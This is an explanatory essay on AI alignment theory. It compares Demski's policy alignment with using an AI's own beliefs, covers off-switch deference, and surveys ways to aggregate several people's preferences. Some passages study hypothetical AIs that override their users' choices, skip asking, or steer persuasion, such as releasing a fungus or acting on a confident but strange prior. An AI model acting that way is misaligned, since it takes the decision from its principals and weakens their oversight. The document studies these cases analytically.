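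The fungus case doesn't show whether the AI or the farmer is right about the fungus. By the AI's figures, holding back leaves her worse off by 90, and by her own, going ahead leaves her worse off by 60. But when she decides which AI to install, she has only her own probabilities to judge by. By those probabilities, an AI that correctly predicts her ranking and follows it can never do worse than one that uses the substitution rule. She therefore has good reason to choose policy alignment, though this doesn't guarantee her a better harvest.

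An AI that follows policy alignment still needs beliefs of its own, since it has to estimate what the person believes and wants, and those estimates could be wrong. But being wrong about the fungus wouldn't be enough to make it release the fungus against her wishes. It would also have to be wrong about her, and she can correct that error by saying no.

### Counterfactual mugging

Demski's other examples come from *updateless decision theory*, in which an agent follows the plan it would have chosen before it learned anything. In *counterfactual mugging*, a reliable predictor called Omega tosses a coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks you for $100. If it lands heads, Omega pays you $10,000, but only if it predicted that you would have paid on tails. Agreeing in advance to pay has an expected value of 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, but once you have seen tails, paying costs you $100 and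 gains you nothing.

Demski replaces the coin with a digit of pi that the AI knows and its user doesn't. The AI refuses to pay because it knows paying will lose money, but the user would want it to pay. The alignment researcher Rohin Shah replied that an AI that knows the digit ought to protect its user from the loss. Demski accepted that the example won't persuade anyone who thinks you should refuse to pay. The fungus case is the better argument because it doesn't depend on that dispute.

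### The lottery ticket

Shah also argued that an AI should buy its user a lottery ticket if it knows the winning numbers. Demski answered that this depends on the user's opinion of the AI. If she thinks its beliefs about lottery tickets are accurate, she will approve of a policy of buying in such cases, and the AI will buy. If she thinks they are inaccurate, she has no reason to want the ticket.

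The two rules probably rarely disagree in this example. Suppose the ticket costs $2 and the prize is $1 million. Counting only money, the user should want the AI to buy the ticket if she thinks its numbers have more than a 1 in 500,000 chance of being right. Even if she thinks only one such tip in 10,000 is correct, the ticket is worth $100 to her. Because the ticket is so cheap, the AI would buy it for nearly any user under policy alignment too, although the example seems to favour the substitution rule. If the AI had to spend $200,000 of her savings to win the same prize, she would need to think it had more than a 20% chance of being right. Fewer people would then think it obvious that the AI should go ahead without asking.

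More fundamentally, Shah argued that an AI with unreliable beliefs is bad at maximising the person's utility. Demski replied that people would have no reason to trust even an AI whose beliefs somehow matched the world exactly. They might reasonably think it overconfident and want to shut it down. Shah answered that an AI with completely accurate beliefs and the true utility function would be good enough, even if it couldn't justify itself to anyone.

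Shah and Demski are partly using different standards. Shah judges an AI by how well things turn out by the person's real utility, while Demski judges it by whether people have good grounds to trust it. But in practice their positions are closer, because Shah doubts that anyone could build an AI that met his standard and generally favours approaches like policy alignment.

### How the AI could do better than the person

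Shah also asked how an AI could outperform people under policy alignment. The usual answer is that the AI predicts outcomes better, but policy alignment seems to rule out that advantage. An AI that only copied what its user would do could never exceed her abilities.

Demski's first answer is that the AI can search for plans its user would never have thought of, then evaluate them by her beliefs and values. The second is that the user may trust some other source more than herself. If she does, or would under conditions the AI can check, she would want the AI to use that source's probabilities instead of her own.

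Another commenter doubted that this works. A person may want to hear the right answer, but the AI has to give a particular answer, and she may think any particular answer is probably wrong. For example, a delivery driver with 20 stops can order them in about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ ways, so she gives any one order almost no chance of being the shortest. She may still be nearly certain that her route planner's answer will be close to the shortest. Demski replied by promising a proof, but the rule's formula already suggests an answer. It uses the driver's probabilities given the AI's evidence, which includes the fact that the planner produced this route. Given that fact, she thinks the route is a good one.

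This works only if she could understand the evidence. Demski admits that an AI's data may include parts no human could understand. The AI would then have to describe its options in simplified form, and it is unclear what makes such a description accurate.

### How much trusted sources recover

Suppose that whenever a source reports probabilities Q, the person's own probabilities become Q as well. The score for an act a under policy alignment is then

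Σₛ P(s | the source reports Q) · u(a(s)) = Σₛ Q(s) · u(a(s))

This is the score under the substitution rule, so complete trust recovers all of that rule's benefits.

The AI doesn't have to find out whether she trusts the source completely. In the market stall example, the AI put the chance of rain at 0.4. If the stallholder's prior was 1/2 and she trusts the AI completely, hearing its forecast lowers her probability to 0.4, and ice cream beats umbrellas by 7.2 to 4. Under the other pair of beliefs and values, her prior was 1/5 and the same forecast lowers it to 1/7. She then seems not to have adopted the AI's figure, but ice cream still beats umbrellas by about 6.4 to 3.6, the same ratio of 1.8. The AI only needs to know what she would want it to order if its forecast came out at 0.4, and she can tell it directly.

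Policy alignment loses some of the benefits when her trust is misplaced. She may reject a good source or rely on a poor one, and Demski admits that people can easily be mistaken about which algorithms to trust. How much this matters depends on how quickly experience would correct her. Suppose she thinks there is a 10% chance that an AI's yes-or-no forecasts are right 90% of the time, and otherwise considers them no better than a coin toss. Ten correct forecasts in a row are (0.9 / 0.5)¹⁰ ≈ 357 times as likely if the forecasts are good as if they are coin tosses. Her odds go from 9 to 1 against to about 40 to 1 in favour, so she should be about 98% sure that the forecasts are good.

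Policy alignment therefore recovers most of the benefits for weather, traffic and other things that the AI forecasts often and the person can check. It recovers much less for an unprecedented plan, such as releasing a new fungus, because the AI has no track record that she would accept. But the AI's mistakes are hardest to detect in advance in such cases, so her caution may be worth the lost benefits.

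### Persuasion and priors that people would change

Shah worried that an AI might explain its plan, win the person's approval and then count the plan as aligned. The explanation would have changed the person's beliefs and values, so the AI would be aligned to something it could manipulate.

Another participant in the discussion said that the AI must judge its actions by the farmer's present attitudes, including actions that would change those attitudes. She might want the AI to show her every trial of the fungus but object to hearing only about the successful ones. An AI that follows policy alignment should then show her all of them, even if showing only the successful ones would be more likely to make her agree. A rule that follows whatever she says after a conversation doesn't protect her from this kind of selection.

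Wei Dai questioned whether people's priors contain anything worth preserving. Someone who is confused about what their prior should be might replace it if a philosopher gave them the right answer. If probabilities measure how real each possible world is, an AI should use its greater intelligence to find the correct ones, but if they measure how much a person cares about each world, the AI should perhaps learn and use that person's probabilities.

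Demski replied that someone who knows they are confused also expects good arguments to change their mind. An AI acting on that person's beliefs would take this into account and might work hard to find such arguments. But Demski accepts policy alignment only as far as updateless decision theory, and does not fully accept either. It is unclear whether anyone would want an AI to use their present prior forever.

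The probabilities people assign are probably incoherent too. If so, the AI has to decide which of a person's beliefs are real and which are mistakes in reasoning, much as the substitution rule requires it to do for their values. Policy alignment avoids separating beliefs from values, but it leaves unsolved Armstrong and Mindermann's problem of separating mistakes from everything else.

### Comparing the rules on one case

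Several rules fall between giving the person's beliefs full authority and ignoring them. Suppose a woman has told her AI to keep her old boiler for another winter. Keeping it is worth 100 to her if it lasts and 0 if it fails, and replacing it now is worth 60. She should keep it if she thinks it has more than a 60% chance of lasting. She puts the chance at 90%, while the AI puts it at 50%, based on records of similar boilers.

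A sensor then detects a drop in pressure. This happens in 60% of boilers that are about to fail and 20% of those that aren't. The reading lowers her probability to

(0.9 × 0.2) / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.6) = 0.75

and the AI's to 0.25. If the AI adds only the reading to her prior, it keeps the boiler. It can work this out without knowing her prior, because shared evidence changes the scores in the same proportion under every pair.

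The AI's estimate is also evidence. Suppose she thinks that the AI would give an estimate as low as 0.25 for 45% of boilers that are going to fail but only 5% of those that will last. Since the estimate already takes the reading into account, her probability becomes

(0.9 × 0.05) / (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.45) = 0.5

and she would want a new boiler. Demski's rule is closer to this version, because the evidence in its formula is everything that the AI knows and believes.

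The AI could also tell her about the reading and its estimate, then ask what she wants it to do. For this, it needs to know very little about her beliefs or values, but it has to reach her in time and explain the evidence without steering her.

A commenter on *Policy Alignment* suggested another compromise as an engineering choice. The AI would use its own beliefs but ask for clarification whenever the result differed too much from that of policy alignment.

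| Rule | Probability that the boiler lasts | Result | What the AI needs to know about her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substitution rule | 0.25 | Replace | Her utilities, separated from her beliefs |
| Her prior and the reading | 0.75 | Keep | Her preferences between acts |
| Her prior and the AI's estimate | 0.5 | Replace | Her preferences, and how she would respond to its estimates |
| Tell her and ask | Whatever she concludes | Her choice | How to reach her and explain the evidence |
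| The AI's beliefs, with a check | 0.25 compared with 0.75 | Ask | Her separated utilities and her likely verdict |

The last rule needs the most information, but it can tolerate some errors. Suppose the AI wrongly thinks she gave the boiler a 0.5 chance of lasting, and rescales her utilities to fit. Keeping the boiler is then worth 180 if it lasts, and replacing it is worth 108 if the old one would have lasted and 12 if it would have failed. With the AI's probability of 0.25, keeping the boiler scores 45 and replacing it scores 36. The substitution rule now gives the same result as her prior and the reading, so the AI keeps the boiler without asking.

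That is a missed opportunity, because she would have replaced the boiler if she had heard the AI's estimate. But the AI has not acted against her view of the reading. If it asks about every disagreement, it acts alone only when it predicts she would approve. An error in separating her beliefs from her values can then cause an unnecessary question or prevent a useful one, but it can't by itself lead to an action she would reject.

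### When asking is worth it to the AI

Whether an AI that uses the substitution rule will ask depends on how much it trusts the answer. Neth's analysis of the off-switch game shows how strict this condition can be. Let G be the probability that an action is good for the user, multiplied by its average benefit when it is. Let L be the probability that it is bad, multiplied by its average harm. Acting at once is worth G − L. If she gives the wrong answer with probability ε, whether the action is good or bad, deferring to her is worth

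(1 − ε) · G − ε · L

so deferring is better when ε is less than L / (G + L).

In the first hotel example, G is 0.6 × 30 = 18 and L is 0.4 × 20 = 8. The assistant should defer as long as the chance of a wrong answer is below 31%. In the second example, it is more confident that she will like the hotel, so G is 40.5, L is 0.5 and the limit falls to 1.2%. For the fungus, G is 95 and L is 5, so the limit is 5%. The AI thinks the farmer is badly mistaken about the fungus, so it has no reason to defer to her.

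Asking is therefore most useful when the person knows something the AI doesn't, such as how much she likes expensive hotels. It is less useful when the AI thinks her answer will rest on a false belief. The AI can often correct this belief by sharing its evidence first, for example by showing the woman in the taxi the closure notice.

An AI may want to hear a person's answer but still not follow it. In the second hotel example, with a 2% chance of a wrong answer, deferring is worth 39.7, while hearing the answer and then deciding freely is worth 40, because the assistant will book the hotel whatever she says. Neth points out that this makes the AI's prior crucial. Designers turned to the off-switch approach because they couldn't specify people's preferences correctly, and specifying the right prior over those preferences is presumably just as hard. A confident AI with a strange prior might,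 without asking anyone, carry out a plan to stop climate change that permanently turned the sky orange.

Policy alignment gives the AI a different reason to defer. If people want to be able to stop an AI even when it thinks they are wrong, the AI should let them, no matter how useful it expects their answer to be. Demski notes that the AI might wrongly conclude that people don't want this, and suggests biasing it to require a lot of evidence before reaching that conclusion.

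### What AI companies tell their models to do

OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave, on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgment where instructions don't cover the situation. The new version also limits how far a model should act on that understanding. OpenAI warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" (quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*).

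The model should consider how a user might respond to relevant information or overlooked consequences, and it can raise these points. For example, it could help someone think again before they send an angry email. But it should not treat its prediction of what the user would eventually decide as a decision they have already made. Mowshowitz takes this to mean that the model should warn people when they are being foolish and then let them go ahead.

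OpenAI's guidance is closest to telling the person and asking. In the boiler case, an AI following policy alignment could order a new boiler if it predicted that its owner would change her mind. A model following OpenAI's guidance would presumably show her the estimate and wait for her answer.

Other parts of the new version support this. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) reports that preferences a model infers from context must never override explicit instructions of equal or higher authority. When something is unclear, sensitive or expensive, the model should state its assumption or ask. For example, an agent that pays bills automatically should check with the user if a payee's bank details have changed. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI also wants its models to be truthful about what they know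 and what they are uncertain about. According to Constantin's *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026), they should not tell people what they seem to want to hear. A model that noticed a false belief behind a request would therefore have little justification for not mentioning it. OpenAI says its models do not yet fully follow the Spec.

In March 2026, OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* gave one reason for having models follow instructions instead of pursuing humanity's benefit on their own. If OpenAI trained them to obey only instructions it considered good for society, the company would be settling moral questions for everyone. This is a stronger reason to defer to people's values than to their factual mistakes, such as being wrong about whether a bridge is open.

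Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. In *Claude's new constitution*, the company describes the document as explaining the values it wants Claude to have and why, with advice on tradeoffs such as balancing honesty with compassion. An AI can face that tradeoff when telling someone that their request rests on a mistake, especially one about their health or family.

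*Desired behaviour for AI advising humans on important decisions*, a proposal from the research organisation Forethought, recommends that an AI adviser state its disagreement, give its reason and then help anyway, because the decision belongs to the user. It also recommends that the adviser be more willing to disagree when the stakes are high. This is good advice when the user can answer, but the taxi has to turn before its passenger wakes up, so it still has to predict what she would want it to do about the closure notice.

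## Can several people's beliefs and values be combined separately?

To combine several people's beliefs and values separately, an AI must already know which are which for each person. Even then, the result may overrule a preference they all share. The AI could instead score each option using each person's own beliefs and values together, then add up the scores. This doesn't require separating beliefs from values, but it makes the AI settle bets between people who disagree about the facts.

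The simplest way to combine people's beliefs and values separately is to average their probabilities, average their utilities, and choose the act with the highest expected utility. This works well when everyone has the same beliefs.

### Harsanyi's theorem

The economist John Harsanyi gave the classic argument for adding up utilities in 1955. He assumed that the members of a group agree on all probabilities, and that they and a planner acting for them all maximise expected utility. The planner also respects the *Pareto principle*, which says that if everyone in the group prefers a to b, or everyone is indifferent between them, the planner must be too. As Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, explain, it follows that the planner's utility is a weighted sum of the members' utilities. For two people, this means

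u₀ = w₁ · u₁ + w₂ · u₂

apart from a constant. The theorem doesn't determine the weights.

With a shared probability P, the planner's score for an act is the weighted sum of the two people's own scores:

Σₛ P(s) · [w₁ · u₁(a(s)) + w₂ · u₂(a(s))] = w₁ · EU₁(a) + w₂ · EU₂(a)

So if both people prefer one act to another and neither weight is negative, the planner can't rank the preferred act lower. The same is true if they share a utility and the planner averages their probabilities. It can fail when they differ in both probabilities and utilities.

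### A duel that both men want

Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler imagine two gentlemen, whom we can call Arthur and Basil, who agree to fight a duel. Either can back out, an outcome both value at 0. Each values winning at 1 and dying at −5, and is 85% sure he will win.

| | Probability that Arthur wins | Utility if Arthur wins | Utility if Basil wins | Expected utility of the duel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
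| Arthur | 0.85 | 1 | −5 | 0.10 |
| Basil | 0.15 | −5 | 1 | 0.10 |
| Averages of the two | 0.50 | −2 | −2 | −2 |

Both men prefer the duel to backing out, but it scores well below backing out when their beliefs and utilities are averaged. This happens because the combined score also includes each man's expected utility calculated with the other man's beliefs. The duel is worth 0.10 to each man under his own beliefs and −4.1 under the other's, and the average of these four figures is −2.

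A better method of combining beliefs and utilities would not solve the problem. In *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation*, Mongin (1995) considers a planner who satisfies Savage's axioms, as the members of the group do, and respects the Pareto principle. If the members' probabilities and utilities are varied enough, the planner has to copy one member. Under a stronger version of the principle, in which one person's preference decides if everyone else is indifferent, no such planner exists for such a group.

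Mongin, in *The Paradox of the Bayesian Experts*, later gave a simpler proof using lotteries with known chances. For two people, it goes as follows. Let P₀ and u₀ be the planner's probability and utility, and choose some outcome that everyone scores at 0. By a version of Harsanyi's theorem, the planner's score for any act must be w₁ · EU₁ + w₂ · EU₂. Now take an act that gives x in state s and the zero outcome everywhere else:

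P₀(s) · u₀(x) = w₁ · P₁(s) · u₁(x) + w₂ · P₂(s) · u₂(x)

An act that gives x in every state shows that u₀(x) = w₁ · u₁(x) + w₂ · u₂(x). Substituting this into the first equation gives

w₁ · [P₀(s) − P₁(s)] · u₁(x) + w₂ · [P₀(s) − P₂(s)] · u₂(x) = 0

This has to be true for every outcome x, so unless one person's utility is a multiple of the other's, both terms must be zero. If both weights are positive, P₀ must equal both P₁ and P₂. So if the two people disagree about the probability of any state, one of them gets no weight. In larger groups, compromises can exist if some members' probabilities or utilities are combinations of the others'.

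### Letting the planner's utility depend on the state

The proof assumes that the planner values x equally in every state. In his 1998 paper on Bayesian experts, Mongin drops this assumption, and the impossibility disappears. The planner can now add up the products of probability and utility for each state:

Σₛ [w₁ · P₁(s) · u₁(a(s)) + w₂ · P₂(s) · u₂(a(s))]

This respects the Pareto principle whenever the weights are positive. With weights of one half, the duel scores 0.05 for the state where Arthur would win and 0.05 for the state where Basil would, so the planner approves it.

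The drawback is that the planner no longer has any particular beliefs. It might think the men are equally matched, or it might think Arthur will almost certainly win but care much more about what happens if he doesn't. Mongin concludes that the planner is no longer Bayesian in any useful sense. For the same reason, the combined score doesn't give an AI the separate utility that the substitution rule requires it to use with its own probabilities.

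Mongin then tries to restore definite probabilities with a method proposed by Karni, Schmeidler and Vind, which asks people what they would choose if the states had stipulated probabilities. If the planner must respect unanimity in these hypothetical choices as well as in real ones, much of the impossibility returns. For any set of states where people's utilities are varied enough, the planner has to copy one person's relative probabilities. The result may hold for only some states, because people's tastes can differ in some and not in others. Two holidaymakers may disagree about rock climbing in good weather but both have no interest in it when it rains. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, in *Shared Preferences and State-Dependent Utilities*, likewise found that two people can compromise only under very restrictive conditions, even with state-dependent utilities.

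### Agreement for opposite reasons

Another way out is to reject the Pareto principle in cases like the duel. In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, Mongin (2015) calls an agreement *spurious* when people share a preference but have conflicting reasons for it. His example is a poor country whose people all want a bridge to a richer neighbour. Some want it because they expect it to end their way of life, which they consider backward. The others love that way of life and expect the bridge to leave it unchanged. Mongin argues that an international organisation shouldn't treat this agreement as a reason to pay for the bridge.

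Spurious agreement is easy to produce. In Savage's framework, if two people have different probabilities and rank some pair of outcomes in opposite orders, there are infinitely many bets that they both want for opposite reasons. But discovering that an agreement is spurious doesn't show that the shared preference is wrong. Gilboa and colleagues claim only that the men's agreement doesn't justify the duel, not that the duel should be stopped.

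They therefore propose a narrower Pareto condition that applies only to *lotteries*, which are acts whose possible results have probabilities everyone agrees on. If everyone is indifferent between two lotteries, the planner must be too. In a version of Savage's framework, they prove that this condition holds exactly when the planner's probability is a weighted sum of the members' probabilities and its utility is a weighted sum of their utilities. Further conditions are needed to rule out negative weights. The planner may then average beliefs and values separately, and may overrule the duellists because they disagree about who will win.

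But to apply the condition, an AI has to know what each man believes. Suppose it rescales their utilities so that it represents each man as believing the duel is an even match.

| | Probability that Arthur wins | Utility if Arthur wins | Utility if Basil wins | Expected utility of the duel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arthur, rescaled | 0.50 | 1.7 | −1.5 | 0.10 |
| Basil, rescaled | 0.50 | −1.5 | 1.7 | 0.10 |
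| Averages of the two | 0.50 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.10 |

Both men still score the duel at 0.10 and backing out at 0. But they now agree about the odds, so their agreement to duel no longer looks spurious, and their averaged beliefs and values favor the duel. An AI that knew only that both men had chosen to fight couldn't tell which table was right. Mongin sets state-dependent utility aside in a footnote to his paper on spurious unanimity. In his paper on Bayesian experts, he points out that a planner who combines beliefs and values separately must first know how to elicit them.

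### Agreement from different evidence

Shared probabilities can mislead a planner too. In an example from Mongin, two people each draw a ball from an urn and put it back, and neither sees the other's ball. Suppose 10% of the balls are white. A planner asks each person how likely it is that the two drew an even number of white balls between them, counting zero as even.

Someone who draws a white ball will answer 10%, because the total is even only if the other ball is also white. Someone who draws a black ball will answer 90%. If both answer 10%, the average is 10%, but the planner can work out that both balls are white, so the total is certainly even. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) raises the same objection to the narrower Pareto condition, since people may agree about probabilities only because they have different private information.

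An AI that serves both people could avoid this mistake by telling each of them what the other saw. It should pool their evidence before it averages their beliefs.

### Vague beliefs

Real people rarely have exact probabilities, and vaguer beliefs might make compromise easier. Suppose each member of a group has a range of plausible probabilities and considers one act at least as good as another only if it does at least as well under every probability in the range. Eric Danan and colleagues showed in 2016 that a planner with its own range can then respect the Pareto principle and give everyone some weight, as long as all the members' ranges overlap.

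Nakamura (2025), in *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?*, shows that this solution is fragile. In his model, people can consider some probabilities in their range more plausible than others. If their tastes vary enough, the planner has to ignore someone unless they all consider the same probability most plausible. For example, if one person thinks the most plausible chance of rain is 40% and another thinks it is 41%, the planner can't give weight to both people, even if both take a wide range of other figures seriously.

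Vague beliefs can also produce spurious agreement between people whose beliefs are identical. Kurata and Nakamura (2025), in *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions*, describe two politicians, Ann and Bob, who are considering a reform. The reform is worth 30 to Ann and −70 to Bob in one state, and the reverse in the other. The status quo is worth 0 to both. Both think the probability of the first state could be anything from 0.2 to 0.8.

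At a probability of 0.8, the reform is worth 0.8 × 30 − 0.2 × 70 = 10 to Ann, and at 0.2 it is also worth 10 to Bob, so neither judges the status quo to be at least as good. A planner that respects this agreement can't judge it to be at least as good either. But the average of their utilities from the reform is −20 in both states, so the status quo is better whatever the probability. Kurata and Nakamura propose respecting such agreements only when people have the same tastes about the outcomes.

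### Priorities that shift with the evidence

Andrew Critch, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, started from a different question. If two people or countries are deciding whether to build a machine together, what would they both agree that it should do? Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, assumes that they know each other's beliefs and still disagree. He looks for *Pareto optimal* policies, which nobody can improve for one player without making them worse for the other, when each player judges by their own beliefs. If the machine can choose between policies at random, these are the policies that maximise

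w₁ · E₁[U₁] + w₂ · E₂[U₂]

for some pair of weights. E₁[U₁] is the first player's expected utility by the first player's own beliefs, and likewise for the second player. This extends policy alignment from one person to two.

Critch's main theorem describes what such a machine does as it learns. After it makes an observation o, it multiplies each player's weight by the probability that the player gave to o:

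new weight of player j ∝ wⱼ · Pⱼ(o)

The machine then uses the new weights to add up the players' expected utilities given the observation o. A player who predicted o well therefore gets more influence over what the machine tries to achieve. If the players have the same beliefs, their relative weights never change, and the result is Harsanyi's weighted sum.

In Critch's example, a robot divides a cake between Alice and Bob. Each scores a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20 and none at 0. Alice thinks there is a 90% chance that the cake will look red to the robot's sensors and a 10% chance that it will look green. Bob is 90% sure that it will look green. Suppose their weights start at 0.5 each and the cake looks red.

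Alice: 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45

Bob: 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05

The new weights, as shares of the total, are 0.9 and 0.1. Giving Alice the whole cake scores 0.9 × 30 = 27, while splitting it scores 20, so she gets all of it.

Now suppose a second cake arrives the next day, Alice and Bob make the same predictions as before, and the cake looks green.

Alice: 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09

Bob: 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09

The weights are equal again. Giving the whole cake to either person now scores only 15, so the robot splits it. If the second cake had also looked red, the weights would have been 0.81 and 0.01, and Alice would have got it too.

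Before the first cake arrives, Alice and Bob both like this arrangement because each is 90% sure of getting the whole cake. That chance is worth 27 to each of them, while an even split would be worth 20. Critch proves that no machine with fixed weights can do as well for both of them, and compares the arrangement to a bet.

In *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, Desai, Critch and Russell (2018) tested the idea on a simulated frozen lake with two goals. One principal wanted the agent to reach goal 1 and believed that its moves always worked. The other wanted it to reach goal 2 and believed that one move in five went astray. The agent first headed for goal 2, but after eight moves in a row had worked, it turned towards goal 1. The second principal had given those eight successes a probability of 0.8⁸, or about 0.17, so the first principal's relative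 weight had grown about sixfold. In another run, the first move went astray. The first principal had thought this impossible, so their weight fell to zero and could never recover.

### What rescaling leaves unchanged

For a single decision, Critch's objective gives an act a the score

Σⱼ wⱼ · Σₛ pⱼ(s) · uⱼ(a(s))

Rescaling doesn't change any product in this sum, so both tables for the duel lead to the same choice. With equal weights, the duel scores 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.10 with either table, whereas the score from separate averages changes from −2 to 0.10.

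The AI has to keep the scale of each person's total fixed. If it rescales Arthur's utilities and then shrinks them so that winning is worth 1 again, his total for the duel falls from 0.10 to about 0.06, and he loses influence for no good reason. The men's choices don't show how the AI should compare their scales in the first place, so somebody has to settle that by bargaining or by judging what is fair.

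The robot's choices after an observation don't depend on which description we use either, but the explanation for them does. Suppose we describe Alice as thinking that red and green are equally likely, and as valuing cake that looks red 1.8 times as much as in the original description. If the cake looks red, giving her all of it contributes 0.5 × 0.5 × 54 = 13.5 to the score, the same as 0.5 × 0.9 × 30 under the original description. She gets the cake under both descriptions, but we could say that the robot is rewarding her for a good prediction under the original one, and giving her the cake when she wants it most under the new one.

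The Jeffrey–Bolker transformation can still change the group's choice. Suppose an act has a desirability of 1 for one person and −0.9 for another, and the alternative has a desirability of 0 for both. If their desirabilities are added with equal weights, the act wins. If the transformation uses c = 1/2 for the first person, the 1 becomes 2/3 while the 0 stays the same, and the act loses. Changing the unit of that person's desirability scale could make the act win again, but it could also change the results of other comparisons. An AI that knows only how each person ranks propositions therefore needs some evidence about their beliefs even to add up their desirabilities.

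### Bets or averages

The best argument for Critch's approach is that people would agree to it. Each person judges a proposed machine by their own beliefs, so a machine that doesn't settle their bets looks worse to each of them. If they can't agree on a shared machine, they may build rival ones, and Critch worries about countries doing this with military AI.

However, the gains exist only in people's expectations. Whatever colour the cake looks, the total utility is 30 when the robot settles the bet and 40 when it splits the cake. In the duel, where the bet also has the better combined score, the total is −4 whoever wins. The loser may also regret the arrangement. Desai and colleagues found that the second principal's expected reward fell sharply once the agent turned towards goal 1, and note that such a principal may be tempted to stop cooperating.

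*No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, 2013) argues that trade based on different tastes is fine because tastes can't be wrong, but trade based on incompatible beliefs suggests that someone is wrong. It proposes that an agreement should count only if some single belief would make everyone prefer the act. Arthur should want to fight only if his chance of winning is above 5/6, and Basil only if Arthur's chance is below 1/6. No single belief would make both want to fight, so the duel fails the test. Under the rescaled description it passes, because both men would want to fight if they believed the chances were even. This test therefore also depends on separating their beliefs from their values.

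Even with the separation, averaging doesn't remove every error of fact, since utilities for outcomes can contain beliefs too, as Mongin also points out.

For small, repeated decisions, a shared assistant can reasonably use the combined score, since the people it serves can see how their bets turn out and renegotiate. When a loss would be permanent, the assistant should first check whether they agree on the decision only because they disagree about the facts. Asking each person how likely they think they are to win may be enough for a rough check. If Arthur and Basil each say they are 85% sure of winning, their chances add up to 170%, so at least one of them is overconfident, and the AI can tell them so before dawn.
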